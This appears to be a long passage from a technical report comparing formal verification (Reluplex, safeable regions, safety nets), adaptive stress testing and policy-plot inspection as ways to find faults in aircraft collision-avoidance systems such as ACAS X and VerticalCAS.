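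Each ReLU is either on, when it passes its sum through, or off, when it gives zero. Fixing every ReLU's setting would leave only linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm, could solve. But each of these networks has 300 ReLUs, and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of settings, too many for a program to try.

Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for the incoming sum and one for the outgoing value, and at first does not enforce the ReLU relation between them. The simplex method finds values that satisfy the linear constraints. Reluplex then looks for a ReLU whose outgoing value is wrong for its incoming sum, corrects it, and repairs any constraints this breaks. If necessary, it considers a ReLU's "on" and "off" cases separately. This is often unnecessary because the permitted ranges already force the ReLU to be on or off, or because the ReLU doesn't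 affect the answer.

A tiny network shows how this works. It has one input x, two ReLUs that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output equal to the first minus the second. The output always equals the input, as in the example that Katz, Barrett and colleagues use. The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 2. The simplex method might first return an input of 0, an outgoing value of 2 for the first ReLU, and 0 for the second. These numbers satisfy the linear constraints, but a ReLU with an incoming sum of 0 can't give 2. Because x is never negative here, the first ReLU must be on, so its outgoing value equals x and is at most 1. The second can only reduce the output, so none of the infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 2.

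Katz, Barrett and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that probably no algorithm is fast in every case. They nevertheless used Reluplex to prove several properties of the ACAS Xu networks. For example, the networks always gave "clear of conflict" when the intruder was sufficiently far away, and never when it was sufficiently close and on a collision course. A network could have both properties and still cause collisions, because they don't cover the states in between. A stronger guarantee would require a property that specified which advisories were acceptable in every state, and safeable regions provided one.

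### VerticalCAS: 3,957 counterexamples behind a good-looking plot

Julian, Jeannin, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) combined the two methods in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*. They built VerticalCAS, a highly simplified open-source system loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS Xa. It has nine advisories, from "clear of conflict" to climbing or descending at 2,500 feet per minute or more. The team computed a table by dynamic programming and trained nine networks to reproduce it, one for each previous advisory.

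Julian and colleagues plotted the same slice of the table and the network, for a climbing aircraft and a level intruder. Both plots looked sensible. If the intruder was above, the advisory was to stop climbing or to descend, and if it was a little below, to keep climbing. The network's boundaries were smoother, as expected of a compressed version of the table. They wrote that the network "appears to represent the table well", but that verification was still needed.

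The team checked whether the network ever gives an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one exists. Reluplex can search only regions with straight edges, but the edges of safeable regions are curved and shift with the aircraft's climb rate. The team therefore divided the climb rates into 100 ranges, each 2 feet per second wide, and assumed the worst case within each. They replaced the curves with straight segments that made the unsafeable regions slightly too large, then cut the regions into small pieces and ran a separate query for each. Cleaveland and colleagues consider the need for straight edges a severe limitation because the relevant regions are inherently curved.

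The 42,032 queries took 11 hours and produced 3,957 counterexamples. That is 9.4% of the queries, although the paper prints 9.14%.

The 9.4% figure is the share of searched pieces that contained at least one bad state, however small the bad area was, and the team searched only places where a particular advisory was unsafeable and another was safeable. It therefore does not measure how often the networks were wrong. Each query could return at most one counterexample, so the count also depends on the size of the pieces. The main run found 456 counterexamples for the network used when no advisory was in force, while a separate run with more queries found over 16,000 for the same network.

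The separate run also tested whether the straight segments had created false counterexamples. The number of counterexamples was nearly the same when the segments made the unsafeable regions slightly too large as when they made them slightly too small, so the approximation can't account for most of the counterexamples.

About two-thirds of the counterexamples, 2,605, were states where the network gave "clear of conflict". Julian and colleagues drew a heat map of those found when no advisory was in force, with time on one axis and relative altitude on the other. They were densest about seven seconds before loss of horizontal separation, so the designers could concentrate further training there. The search had left out states where no advisory was safeable, which produced a blank area in the middle of the map. The map's rough vertical stripes, like van Beek's sawtooth edges, came from the method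 rather than the policy, because the solver tends to return points on the edge of a piece rather than inside it.

A counterexample is only a list of numbers, such as an altitude, two climb rates and a time. To find out what had gone wrong, the team plotted the policy around individual counterexamples and drew the unsafeable region on top.

In one of these plots, the unsafeable region for "clear of conflict" extended well into a large area where the network gave that advisory. The intruder was close in altitude and time, and another advisory would still have been safeable. Julian and colleagues concluded that a collision was imminent and that the policy and the network needed changing. They did not report checking the table in the same way, so it isn't clear whether the fault came from the table or arose in the network. If the table had the same fault, the two plots would have matched, and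 comparing them would not have revealed it.

The other plot was for a state where the network advised a descent. Only climbing was safeable on one side of a certain point, and only descending on the other, so to satisfy the property, the network had to switch between "climb" and "descend" exactly at that point. Its boundary was slightly off, and between the boundary and the point, the network gave the opposite of the only safeable advisory.

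Technically, this second counterexample is genuine, because in the model the other advisory would have avoided an NMAC. But a trained network only approximates its table, and Julian and colleagues judged it too strict to require the network to change advisory at an exact point. They suggested checking only states where at least two advisories are safeable, which would leave the network some room to switch. This would remove many of the boundary cases, but it would also give up any guarantee in states where exactly one advisory works.

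The solver could not tell the two states apart and reported both as violations of the same property. The team saw the difference when they looked at the plots. They found many boundary counterexamples but did not count them, so the study does not show how many of the 3,957 were serious.

### When a missing advisory is a fault

Inspection could have shown that the network gave "clear of conflict" shortly before a possible collision, but not that this was wrong, because the optimal policies described earlier also stop alerting at that stage, in the notch where no advisory would help. The VerticalCAS table did the same, and its designers overrode it by using the advisory for six seconds whenever fewer than six seconds remained.

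Suppose an aircraft is flying level, the strongest available advisories are to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, and the pilot responds at once. If the intruder is level at the same altitude, the aircraft needs 5.6 seconds to get 100 feet away. If the intruder is 80 feet higher, the aircraft needs only 2.2 seconds to descend the other 20 feet. With four seconds left, a missing advisory is a fault only in the second case, because there is no longer time to get 100 feet away in the first. The two cases look alike on the plot because both points are the colour for "clear of conflict" and are only 80 feet apart on an axis that may span 2,000.

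The dividing line also moves if either aircraft is climbing or descending, if the pilot reacts late, or if the system can issue a stronger advisory a second later. A practised reader might learn roughly where the line lies in one slice of the policy, but would have to work it out again for the next. But the fault is easy to see once someone has computed the safeable region and drawn it over the policy.

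### Verification since then

None of the percentages above is an estimate for a system in service. Run 12 of the ACAS X table is more than 12 years old and predates the industry standard for ACAS Xa, which appeared in October 2018. VerticalCAS was never meant for use in aircraft.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, review the state of the field in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Reluplex showed that verification was feasible for small networks, but its computing time grows exponentially with network size, which in practice limits it to bounded regions. Other tools, which usually scale better, use reachability analysis to calculate a set that contains every output a given set of inputs could produce. However, a 2023 comparison of several methods for collision avoidance found none that was both scalable and complete, meaning certain to reach a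 definite answer. Researchers are still extending Reluplex. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, adapts it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

According to Christensen and colleagues, formal methods can give strong guarantees for selected properties, but nobody had used them to show that a network agrees with its table everywhere. They propose to build in that agreement with a *safety net*, which combines the network with a small table of corrections for its known mistakes. After training, a computer compares the network with the original table at every grid point and stores the correct advisory wherever they differ. In flight, the system looks for the current state in the small table first and uses the network only if the state isn't there.

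They tested the idea on VerticalCAS and on its horizontal counterpart, HorizontalCAS.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Correcting the last few percent can take a lot of storage. In the vertical system, the corrections take up about 150 times as much space as the networks. The total of 223 MiB would fit in the 512 megabytes of a recent flight management computer, but would exceed the limit of about 120 megabytes that the 2018 compression study estimated for older hardware. Christensen and colleagues expect a more compact file format to reduce the total to about 20 MiB. The real ACAS X tables cover many more states, so a safety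 net for them would be considerably larger.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's draft guidance on machine learning calls for evidence that a trained model meets its specification throughout its intended operating conditions. Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net satisfies several of these requirements by construction, because a computer has checked every permitted input. This is true only because they redefine the permitted inputs as points on a grid. Real altitudes and speeds vary continuously, so the system rounds them to the nearest grid point before choosing an advisory, whereas ACAS X interpolates between points. An earlier safety net, from 2021, covered continuous regions, which were checked with Reluplex and other tools, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and with the time to loss of vertical separation fixed at zero.

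A safety net guarantees agreement with the table, not safety. If the table's advisory is "do not climb" in a state where that causes an NMAC, the safety net will issue the same advisory. Someone still has to check the table, as Jeannin and colleagues did for run 13.

### What a proof leaves out

Critics of verification object that a proof covers only the stated property and the model behind it, and the aircraft studies support this objection. Jeannin and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and an intruder without a collision-avoidance system. They also checked only the stored scores, although ACAS X adjusts these in flight, for instance when the aircraft is near the ground. The VerticalCAS check assumed that pilots respond immediately. Separate proofs cover the combined behavior of the controller and aircraft over time, but they also need a model of how the aircraft moves.

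A property can also omit something important. A system that issued advisories in every encounter, however distant the intruder, could pass the safeable test and be useless to pilots. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that their regions are based only on safety, while ACAS X also has to limit unnecessary alerts. The test also would not have penalised early combined manoeuvres like those that Cone and colleagues noticed in a policy plot. Engineers have to notice such behaviour before they can write a property that forbids it.

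This objection is a good reason not to treat a proof as a complete safety case, but it doesn't justify relying on plots instead. Someone who judges from a plot that the aircraft has enough time to climb is also making assumptions about pilots, intruders and climb rates, usually without writing them down. The verifiers' assumptions were explicit, so other researchers could see which ones mattered and remove them. They then replaced the single permanent advisory with safeable regions, and the straight-flying intruder with one that manoeuvres.

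Jeannin and colleagues also discussed with the ACAS X team how to use the regions before the whole table had passed. The system could check each advisory just before issuing it and substitute a provably safe one if the advisory failed. The guarantee would then apply to any version of the table on board, but only while both aircraft behaved as assumed in the model.

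## The case for adversarial search: failures that unfold over a whole encounter

A reader of a policy plot judges one decision at a time, and the check on VerticalCAS also examined decisions individually. But a near mid-air collision (NMAC) often requires a turn, a late advisory, a slow response and an unhelpful second advisory, all within half a minute, and each may look reasonable on its own. Advocates of adversarial search therefore want to test whole encounters, running the actual software.

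Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) accept in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that only formal methods can prove that no failures remain, but they object that these methods don't scale to a system as large as ACAS X. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, also by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, points out that the studies that did verify ACAS X covered core components and used simplified models of aircraft and pilots. A simulator can run the complete software because it only has to compute what happens next.

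Failures are rare, which makes them hard to study by simulation. In the textbook's head-on problem, 10,000 random encounters with the optimal policy included just three collisions. *Policy Validation* gives a 95% confidence interval for the collision probability that runs from slightly below zero to 6.4 in 10,000. The relative error of such an estimate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of failures seen, so it is 58% for three collisions. Reducing it to 10% would take about 100 collisions, which would require more than 300,000 encounters.

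ACAS X fails even less often. Lee and colleagues cite an NMAC probability of 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ for a late prototype, or about one encounter in 5,700, based on nearly six million simulated encounters. Engineers can therefore measure the failure rate by random simulation if they run enough encounters. But most of the computing time goes into encounters where nothing happens, so random simulation is a slow way to learn how the system fails.

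### How adaptive stress testing works

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced a more directed search. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary rather than the collision-avoidance system. The adversary controls the system's surroundings and is rewarded for causing an NMAC through a likely sequence of events.

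The adversary treats the simulator as a black box, so it needs no access to the logic behind the advisories. For each second of the encounter, it picks a *disturbance*, a value for whatever is random in the simulation, such as how a pilot steers. The simulator then moves the aircraft forward and returns the likelihood of that disturbance, whether an NMAC has occurred, and the miss distance.

The reward for disturbance x in state s is

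R(s, x) = R_E if the encounter has ended in an NMAC

R(s, x) = −d if it has ended without one

R(s, x) = log p(x | s) at every step before the end.

Here R_E is a fixed bonus of zero or more, d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point, and p(x | s) is the likelihood of the disturbance according to a statistical model of air traffic. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so the sum over all the steps measures how likely the whole sequence was. The likelihood term matters because an adversary free to do anything can nearly always cause a collision, for instance by having one pilot swerve into the other at the last moment. The miss distance lets the adversary learn before it has found any failure, because a near miss scores better than a pass at two miles.

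Suppose R_E is zero and d is in feet. A sequence with likelihood 10⁻³ that misses by 800 feet scores −807. One with likelihood 10⁻⁶ that misses by 300 feet scores −314, which is a better score even though the sequence is less likely. An NMAC with likelihood 10⁻¹⁰ scores −23, and one with likelihood 10⁻⁸ scores −18. Once the adversary has found an NMAC, it can improve its score only by finding a more likely one.

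The Federal Aviation Administration supplied the ACAS X prototypes as compiled programs with hidden internal memory, so the testers could not set the simulator to a chosen state. Instead, they controlled its random number generator through seeds, starting values that each determine a fixed series of numbers. The adversary picks a seed for each second, and the simulator uses it to draw the pilots' commands. The same list of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds up to that point.

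To find the best list, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the start of the encounter, and each branch is a seed for the next second. At each point the algorithm follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / n)

where Q is the average reward that earlier rounds collected from that branch onwards, N is the number of visits to the point, n is the number of times the algorithm has taken the branch, and c is a constant. The square root is large for branches with few visits, so the algorithm keeps exploring instead of settling on the first promising one. It also adds new seeds as visits accumulate, but slowly: with the settings Lee and colleagues used, a point with 100 visits has about 25 branches. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, the algorithm adds it and completes the encounter with random seeds. It then updates Q for every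 branch it took and begins another round from the root.

### Eighteen NMACs in a hundred encounters

Lee and colleagues tested Run 13 of ACAS Xa, the run whose table Jeannin and colleagues had compared with their safe regions. Both aircraft carried the system. Their starting positions came from a model based on US radar data, and the sensors had no noise. The pilots always obeyed, but they took five seconds to respond to a first advisory and three to respond to any later one. During the first delay they kept to their intended maneuvers, which the adversary chose. The adversary also controlled their turns and changes of speed throughout.

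With 2,000 rounds of search for each starting position, the adversary found an NMAC in 18 of 100 encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time on a laptop, random simulation found none. The adversary chose the pilots' manoeuvres, so the 18% is not a failure rate for ACAS Xa. In the other 82 encounters, an NMAC may have been impossible from the starting position, or the search may have missed one.

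The team then sorted the NMACs into groups by hand but does not report how many fell into each. Most of the NMACs had several causes.

In several encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to the first advisory. The 2020 journal version of *Adaptive Stress Testing* lists the advisories for one of them. ACAS X issued a climb advisory to the first aircraft. The two aircraft crossed before its pilot responded, so it began its climb from below the other. ACAS X then reversed both advisories, to a descent for the first aircraft and a climb for the second. The pilots needed another three seconds to respond, and the NMAC occurred 36 seconds into the encounter.

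Other NMACs involved high turn rates or high vertical rates. In one encounter, one aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended fast. The turn quickly shortened the time left before the NMAC, and ACAS X did not attempt a reversal.

In a third group, the pilot manoeuvred against the advisory during the delay before complying. ACAS X resolved most of these cases, and the pilot usually had to manoeuvre very aggressively to cause an NMAC. In other encounters, two aircraft in level flight were about to pass at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated towards the other, leaving too little time for any advisory to work.

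### Three aircraft

Lee and colleagues also tested encounters between three aircraft, spaced evenly around a circle and all heading for the centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds. The search found near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in 25 of 100 encounters, using half as many rounds per encounter as in the two-aircraft tests.

Some of these failures came from the way the systems coordinate. Katz and colleagues explain that one aircraft in a pair sends the other a message such as "do not climb", and ACAS X heavily penalizes any advisory that would violate it. With three aircraft, one may receive contradictory messages from the other two. Normally it stays level and the others go around it. In the encounters the search found, all three received contradictory messages, so ACAS X gave them all the same climb rate and they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The developers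 already knew of this problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

In other cases the aircraft had too little room to maneuver. In one encounter, an aircraft had to avoid a second aircraft below it while a third descended from above, and Lee and colleagues doubted that any advisory could have resolved the conflict.

### Which of these could a policy plot show?

A plot of the vertical logic can only use the table's variables as axes: relative altitude, the two climb rates, the time to loss of horizontal separation and the previous advisory.

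| Kind of failure | Could it appear on a policy plot? |
|---|---|
| Altitude crossing during the pilot's delay | Partly. Altitude and both climb rates are variables, but the time since the advisory is not |
| High vertical rate | Yes, in slices for fast climbs and descents |
| High turn rate | No. The table reduces all horizontal motion to one time |
| Pilot first manoeuvres against the advisory | Only the result, such as a descending aircraft whose previous advisory was to climb |
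| Sudden vertical acceleration | No. Acceleration is not a variable |
| Contradictory messages among three aircraft | No. The table covers one intruder, and the system applies the messages afterwards |
| Too little room between two intruders | Only if someone plots the combined decision with one intruder fixed, as Li and colleagues did |

Altitude crossing is the most interesting of these for the dispute over inspection, because the plot contains nearly all the relevant information. If two aircraft converge vertically at 40 feet per second, any intruder within 200 feet of one's own altitude will cross it before a pilot with a five-second delay begins to respond. An engineer could shade that band on the slice and check which advisories fall inside it. But the engineer would have to think of doing this, and would then need the slices for other previous advisories to see whether a reversal would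 come in time.

A policy plot is likely to be reassuring about encounters in which a sudden acceleration leads to a near mid-air collision (NMAC). It shows no advisory for two aircraft in level flight with ample vertical separation, as the designers intended. Lee and colleagues note that earlier alerts would prevent some of these NMACs but would increase the alert rate.

### Failures that the older system avoids

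A search for NMACs also finds encounters that no system could have resolved. Differential stress testing reduces this problem by running the system under test in one simulator and a baseline in another. The adversary gives both simulators the same seeds. It earns the usual reward for an NMAC or a small miss distance in the first simulator, and the opposite reward in the second. Its score also includes the log-likelihoods of both sequences.

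Lee and colleagues looked for encounters in which Run 15 of ACAS Xa had an NMAC and TCAS did not. They added a large penalty to steer the search away from cases where pilots accelerate hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X team already knew about those. They ran 2,700 searches of three hours each, about 11 months on a single processor, and kept the ten best sequences from each. Of these 27,000 sequences, 28 ended in an NMAC with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and those 28 came from only ten starting positions.

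In one of them, the two aircraft start out heading away from each other but turning so that their paths will converge. After 25 seconds they tighten their turns, and the time to closest approach drops rapidly. At 31 seconds, ACAS X tells the first aircraft to climb and the second to descend, which requires them to cross in altitude. The pilots begin to manoeuvre five seconds later, at 36 seconds, and the NMAC occurs at 40 seconds.

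Four seconds is not enough for such a crossing. An aircraft accelerating vertically from level flight at a quarter of gravity to 1,500 feet per minute climbs or descends about 61 feet in that time. If two level aircraft started 150 feet apart, the manoeuvres would leave them within 30 feet of each other. In the parallel simulation, TCAS alerted both aircraft earlier, sent the first down and the second up, and avoided the NMAC.

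On a plot of the vertical logic, the point representing an encounter normally moves about one second closer to the collision each second. A tightening turn makes the point jump, skipping the part of the alerting region where an advisory would have worked. The policy may therefore fail in such an encounter even if it is correct at every point on the plot.

In another of the 28, the advisories caused the NMAC. The aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. With TCAS, which issued no advisory, they passed safely. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they were moving too fast and crossed anyway. It then issued stronger advisories in the same directions, which brought them back together. The search thus found much the same weakness as the proof-based comparison by Jeannin and colleagues, in which a "do not climb" advisory in Run 13 made a safe crossing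 unsafe.

Lee and colleagues also searched for the reverse case, encounters in which only TCAS failed. They found 39 NMACs from 22 starting positions. In one, the aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issued its first advisories just as they crossed in altitude. Because of the pilots' delays, each response came after the aircraft had swapped vertical positions, and they crossed three times before the NMAC.

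The counts favour ACAS X, and so does random simulation, where its NMAC probability was between 17% and 54% lower than that of TCAS, depending on the set of encounters. But the counts alone would be weak evidence, because many of the sequences share a starting position and the comparison within each pair is not entirely fair. Once the two systems issue different advisories, the same seeds can produce different manoeuvres in the two simulators, and the adversary is rewarded when the aircraft in the baseline simulation miss each other widely. TCAS may therefore have avoided some NMACs partly because the manoeuvres in its simulator happened to be more favourable.

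### What a failed search is worth

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe using the probability of the most likely failure as an upper bound on the probability of any other. This works only if the search has found the most likely failure, and they warn that it can get stuck on a less likely one. The bound also applies to each failure separately, so many unlikely failures could still add up to a substantial risk. Unlike a completed proof, a search that finds no failures does not rule them out.

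The results also depend on the simulator. Lee and colleagues assumed that sensors were perfect and that pilots always complied after a fixed delay. Stroeve argues in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that these omissions are serious. In Stroeve's simulations, pilot performance affected the outcome much more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa, and modelling sensor errors often raised the estimated NMAC probability above conventional figures. An adversary could also control sensor errors and response times, which Lee and colleagues suggest adding, but it can exploit only what the simulator includes. An omission can also make the system look worse than it is. For example, the simulated pilots received no early warnings of nearby traffic, and real pilots who receive them are less likely to manoeuvre suddenly towards it.

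Critics most often complain that adversarial search produces failures too improbable to matter. Lee and colleagues concede much of this, since they judged all 28 differential NMACs to be operationally rare and were unsure whether aircraft could even get into the starting positions of the encounter with the tightening turns. The printed likelihoods, which range from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴ for the NMACs with ACAS X alone, help to rank those encounters. But they are probability densities rather than probabilities, so a value of 10⁻⁴ does not mean that the encounter happens once in 10,000 flights.

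Engineers therefore still have to replay each failure and decide whether it is a concern. If it is, *Policy Validation* suggests responses such as stronger manoeuvres, a lower penalty for changing advisories, a finer grid for the table, or not deploying the system. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of ACAS X, and the results became part of its certification case.

A search can also help estimate how likely failures are, through importance sampling. This method simulates dangerous encounters more often than they really occur, then gives each one less weight to compensate. In the textbook's example, choosing harder starting positions this way produced 939 collisions in 50,000 simulations instead of 246, and the estimate stabilized much sooner.

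Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, used a trained adversary to choose the dangerous cases. They tested this on a toy runway problem with a known failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, for which random simulation would produce an average of one failure in about 2.5 trillion runs. With ten million runs, they estimated the probability at 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. They also trained an adversary against ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, and it caused a failure in 97% of attempts. That figure measures the adversary's skill, and their presentation does not give a failure probability for ACAS sXu in ordinary traffic.

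## How much of a policy a set of plots can cover

Advocates of formal verification and of adversarial search both complain that policy plots show only a small part of the policy, however carefully someone reads them. How much this matters depends mainly on the size of the fault.

### The chance of meeting a fault

Suppose a controller misbehaves whenever each state variable lies within a certain range, so that the fault fills a box in the space of states. A slice passes through the box only if every variable the engineer has fixed lies inside the fault's range. If the engineer picks those values at random, evenly over their full ranges, the chance of this is

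p = w₁ × w₂ × … × wₖ

where k is the number of fixed variables and wᵢ is the share of the i-th variable's range that the fault occupies. The two variables on the axes don't enter the product because the plot shows all their values. The chance that n slices all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of at least one hit takes

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p slices.

Plots of the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu normally have range and bearing on their axes. The previous advisory and the time to loss of vertical separation determine which of the 45 small networks applies, so each plot is a slice through that network's inputs at a fixed relative heading and two fixed speeds. A fault that spans a tenth of the range of each of these three inputs is not small. With the input ranges that Katz, Barrett and colleagues list, it covers 36 degrees of heading, 110 feet per second of own speed and 120 feet per second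 of intruder speed. Yet only one random slice in 1,000 crosses it, so an engineer needs about 3,000 plots of the right network for a 95% chance of including it. If the fault is in just one of the 45 networks and the engineer spreads the slices over all of them, the number rises to about 135,000.

An engineer can do better by spacing the slices evenly. If a fault spans a tenth of a variable's range, at least one of ten evenly spaced values will fall inside it. Ten values for each of three variables make 1,000 slices per network, or 45,000 in all, and at least one is certain to cross this fault. For a fault that spans a hundredth of each range, the same method needs a million slices per network.

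The stored table has 280,800 slices on the grid that Boniol and colleagues list. At ten seconds each, one person could look at all of them in 780 hours, which would be tedious but possible. A network also gives advisories between the grid points, so those slices would not cover its whole policy.

The vertical logic is far easier to cover because it has fewer variables. With altitude and time on the axes, only the two climb rates and the previous advisory vary between plots. If a fault occurs under one previous advisory and spans a tenth of the range of each climb rate, about 300 random plots for that advisory give a 95% chance of showing it.

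Adding aircraft to an encounter reduces the share of the policy that each plot can cover. Li and colleagues plotted slices of a four-aircraft encounter, fixing every heading and the positions of all but one intruder. Measured relative to one's own aircraft, those are seven fixed quantities, not counting speeds. A fault that spans a tenth of the range of each quantity would appear in one in ten million random slices.

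### How large the fault looks

Even when a slice passes through a fault, the reader has to notice it. On a plot of 500 by 500 pixels, a fault spanning a tenth of each axis fills 2,500 pixels, or 1% of the picture, which is hard to overlook in an area that should be a single colour. A fault spanning a hundredth of each axis fills 25 pixels and looks like a speck. If the plot has only one point for each stored state (41 ranges by 39 bearings), the larger fault covers about 16 points. The smaller one is narrower than the average gap between points and will usually fall between them.

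Converting range and bearing to map coordinates shrinks the faults closest to the aircraft. Suppose the 500-pixel plot extends to the networks' maximum range of 60,760 feet in every direction. A fault that covers a tenth of the range and a tenth of the bearings then fills about 3,700 pixels at the outer edge, but only about 200 next to the aircraft.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that 42 networks never give "clear of conflict" when a fast intruder approaches head-on, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. On this plot, that region covers about one pixel. Cropping the plot to 10,000 feet in each direction enlarges the region to 37 pixels, so an engineer would need plots at more than one scale.

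An error rate gives only a rough idea of how many plots are enough. The large network in the compression study disagreed with its table in about 2.4 million of 120 million states. If these disagreements were spread evenly, a slice of 1,600 points would contain about 32 of them. If they were packed together, they could fill about 1,500 slices and leave the other 73,500 with none. Even then, about 150 random slices would have a 95% chance of including some disagreements. But the dangerous ones could be a tiny fraction of the total, and all 150 slices could miss them.

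### Slices chosen by experts

Defenders of inspection reply that engineers don't pick slices at random. For the head-on region above, the property also restricts the heading to a range of about 2.4 degrees and each speed to roughly the top fifth of its range, so a random slice has about one chance in 3,800 of entering the region. But an engineer who knows which encounters are dangerous would probably start by plotting two fast aircraft meeting head-on.

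Experts also know how a policy should change from one slice to the next. Julian and colleagues plotted head-on encounters and a crossing at 90 degrees. When more time remained before loss of vertical separation, the policy advised strong turns in a smaller region. After an advisory to turn right, it favoured right turns, which reduces reversals. Both changes make sense, and a reader who can predict such trends learns more from a few plots than the formula suggests.

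The defenders also argue that policies are mostly smooth, so neighbouring slices look alike and a large fault shows up in many of them. The formula supports the point about large faults. A fault that spans half of the heading range and half of each speed range appears in one in eight random slices, so 23 random plots give a 95% chance of finding it.

These arguments are strongest for large faults in situations that experts already consider dangerous. Katz, Barrett and colleagues found a fault in a different situation. The previous advisory was "weak left", vertical separation would be lost in 100 seconds, and the intruder was behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction. The network should have either continued the weak left turn or given "clear of conflict", but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. The network also disagreed with the table there, a discrepancy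 that had already appeared in simulations.

Few engineers would think to plot an intruder behind the aircraft with 100 seconds to spare. A random slice of the 45 networks has about one chance in 5,200 of entering the region that was checked, and the fault may occupy only a small part of that region. With so much time left, the fault would probably cause an unnecessary turn rather than a collision.

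A proof covers a region of the input space completely, but that region may be tiny. The program Reluplex needed more than five hours to prove that one network advises a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. The proof covered about six billionths of the network's input space. When Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried to prove a property that spanned the full input space of another network, Reluplex ran out of time.

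The argument from smoothness is hard to apply to the pruned networks in the compression study, whose changes were "sporadic and global". Such faults may be narrow in every direction, so a slice without faults is only weak evidence that neighbouring slices have none.

But such widespread damage is easy to detect, even from plots of a single encounter. An engineer can therefore use a few plots to reject a badly damaged network, but not to find every damaged state, and could easily miss a small fault in an otherwise sound network.

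### Colouring by consequence

Instead of the chosen action, a plot can show how likely the aircraft is to collide if it follows the policy from each state onwards. *Policy Validation* does this for the optimal and simple policies in its head-on problem. The calculation is the same backward recursion as in dynamic programming, except that the policy has already chosen the action, so there is nothing to minimise:

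F(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) F(s′)

Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and F is 1 for a collision at time zero and 0 for a miss. Each colour reflects everything that might happen later in the encounter.

In these plots, the optimal policy is quite safe with more than 20 seconds left. With little time left, even the optimal policy has a high risk because the aircraft cannot accelerate fast enough. The simple policy is riskier overall, most noticeably in the slice for an aircraft climbing at 5 m/s, where the risk is significant even with more than 20 seconds left. The textbook attributes this partly to the policy not accounting for the climb rate. The textbook also places the intruder below the aircraft, which looks like a slip because a climbing aircraft is in danger from an intruder above it. Someone who saw only the slice for level flight could easily underestimate this risk.

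A single plot with altitude on one axis and climb rate on the other would reveal the defect at every climb rate. The textbook also plots the optimal policy's collision risk on these axes, 20 seconds before the potential collision. The simple policy's alerting region would be a strip 100 m wide, covering the same altitudes at every climb rate. The dangerous region slopes, because an aircraft that climbs faster can reach the intruder from further below. But seven variables can be paired in 21 ways, and each pair leaves five others to hold fixed.

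*Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) has a similar example with a learned controller for a drifting car. The state has seven variables, plus the time remaining. The plots use colour to show the estimated probability of reaching a steady drift without losing control, and arrows to show the direction in which the car's state is moving. On a plot of sideslip (the angle between where the car points and where it travels) against yaw rate (how fast it rotates), one starting state looks recoverable because the simulated runs head towards the high-probability region. On a plot of the car's position and heading relative to the road, the same runs leave the region from which the drift can be reached. The colour at the starting state was more reliable than the arrows, since the estimated probability there was not high.

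### Remedies and their costs

Colouring each pixel by the worst case over all values of the hidden variables avoids having to choose values for them. An engineer could mark an intruder position red if the network gives a wrong advisory there for at least one combination of heading and speeds. On Boniol and colleagues' grid, each pixel would summarise 5,616 combinations, and 50 plots would replace 280,800. A plot of 500 by 500 pixels would take 1.4 billion evaluations of the network and could still miss faults between the tested values.

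This approach misses fewer faults but raises many more false alarms. If "wrong" means any disagreement with the table, and a network disagrees in 2.02% of states spread evenly, each pixel covers about 113 disagreements and the whole plot is red. Marking only dangerous disagreements would help, but it requires a definition of "dangerous", and the main attraction of inspection was that it didn't need one. Colouring by the average instead can make faults too faint to see, because a fault that spans a tenth of each hidden variable would change the shade of a pixel by a thousandth of the full scale.

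Interactive tools let the user move through the hidden variables instead. *Interactive visualization for testing Markov Decision Processes* (McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues, 2016) presents MDPvis, which displays simulated runs rather than a map of decisions. Histograms show how each variable is distributed at a chosen time, and fan charts show how its spread changes over time. When the user selects a range of values in one chart, the others show only the matching runs. The user can also adjust the rewards or the policy, run the simulator again and compare the two sets of runs.

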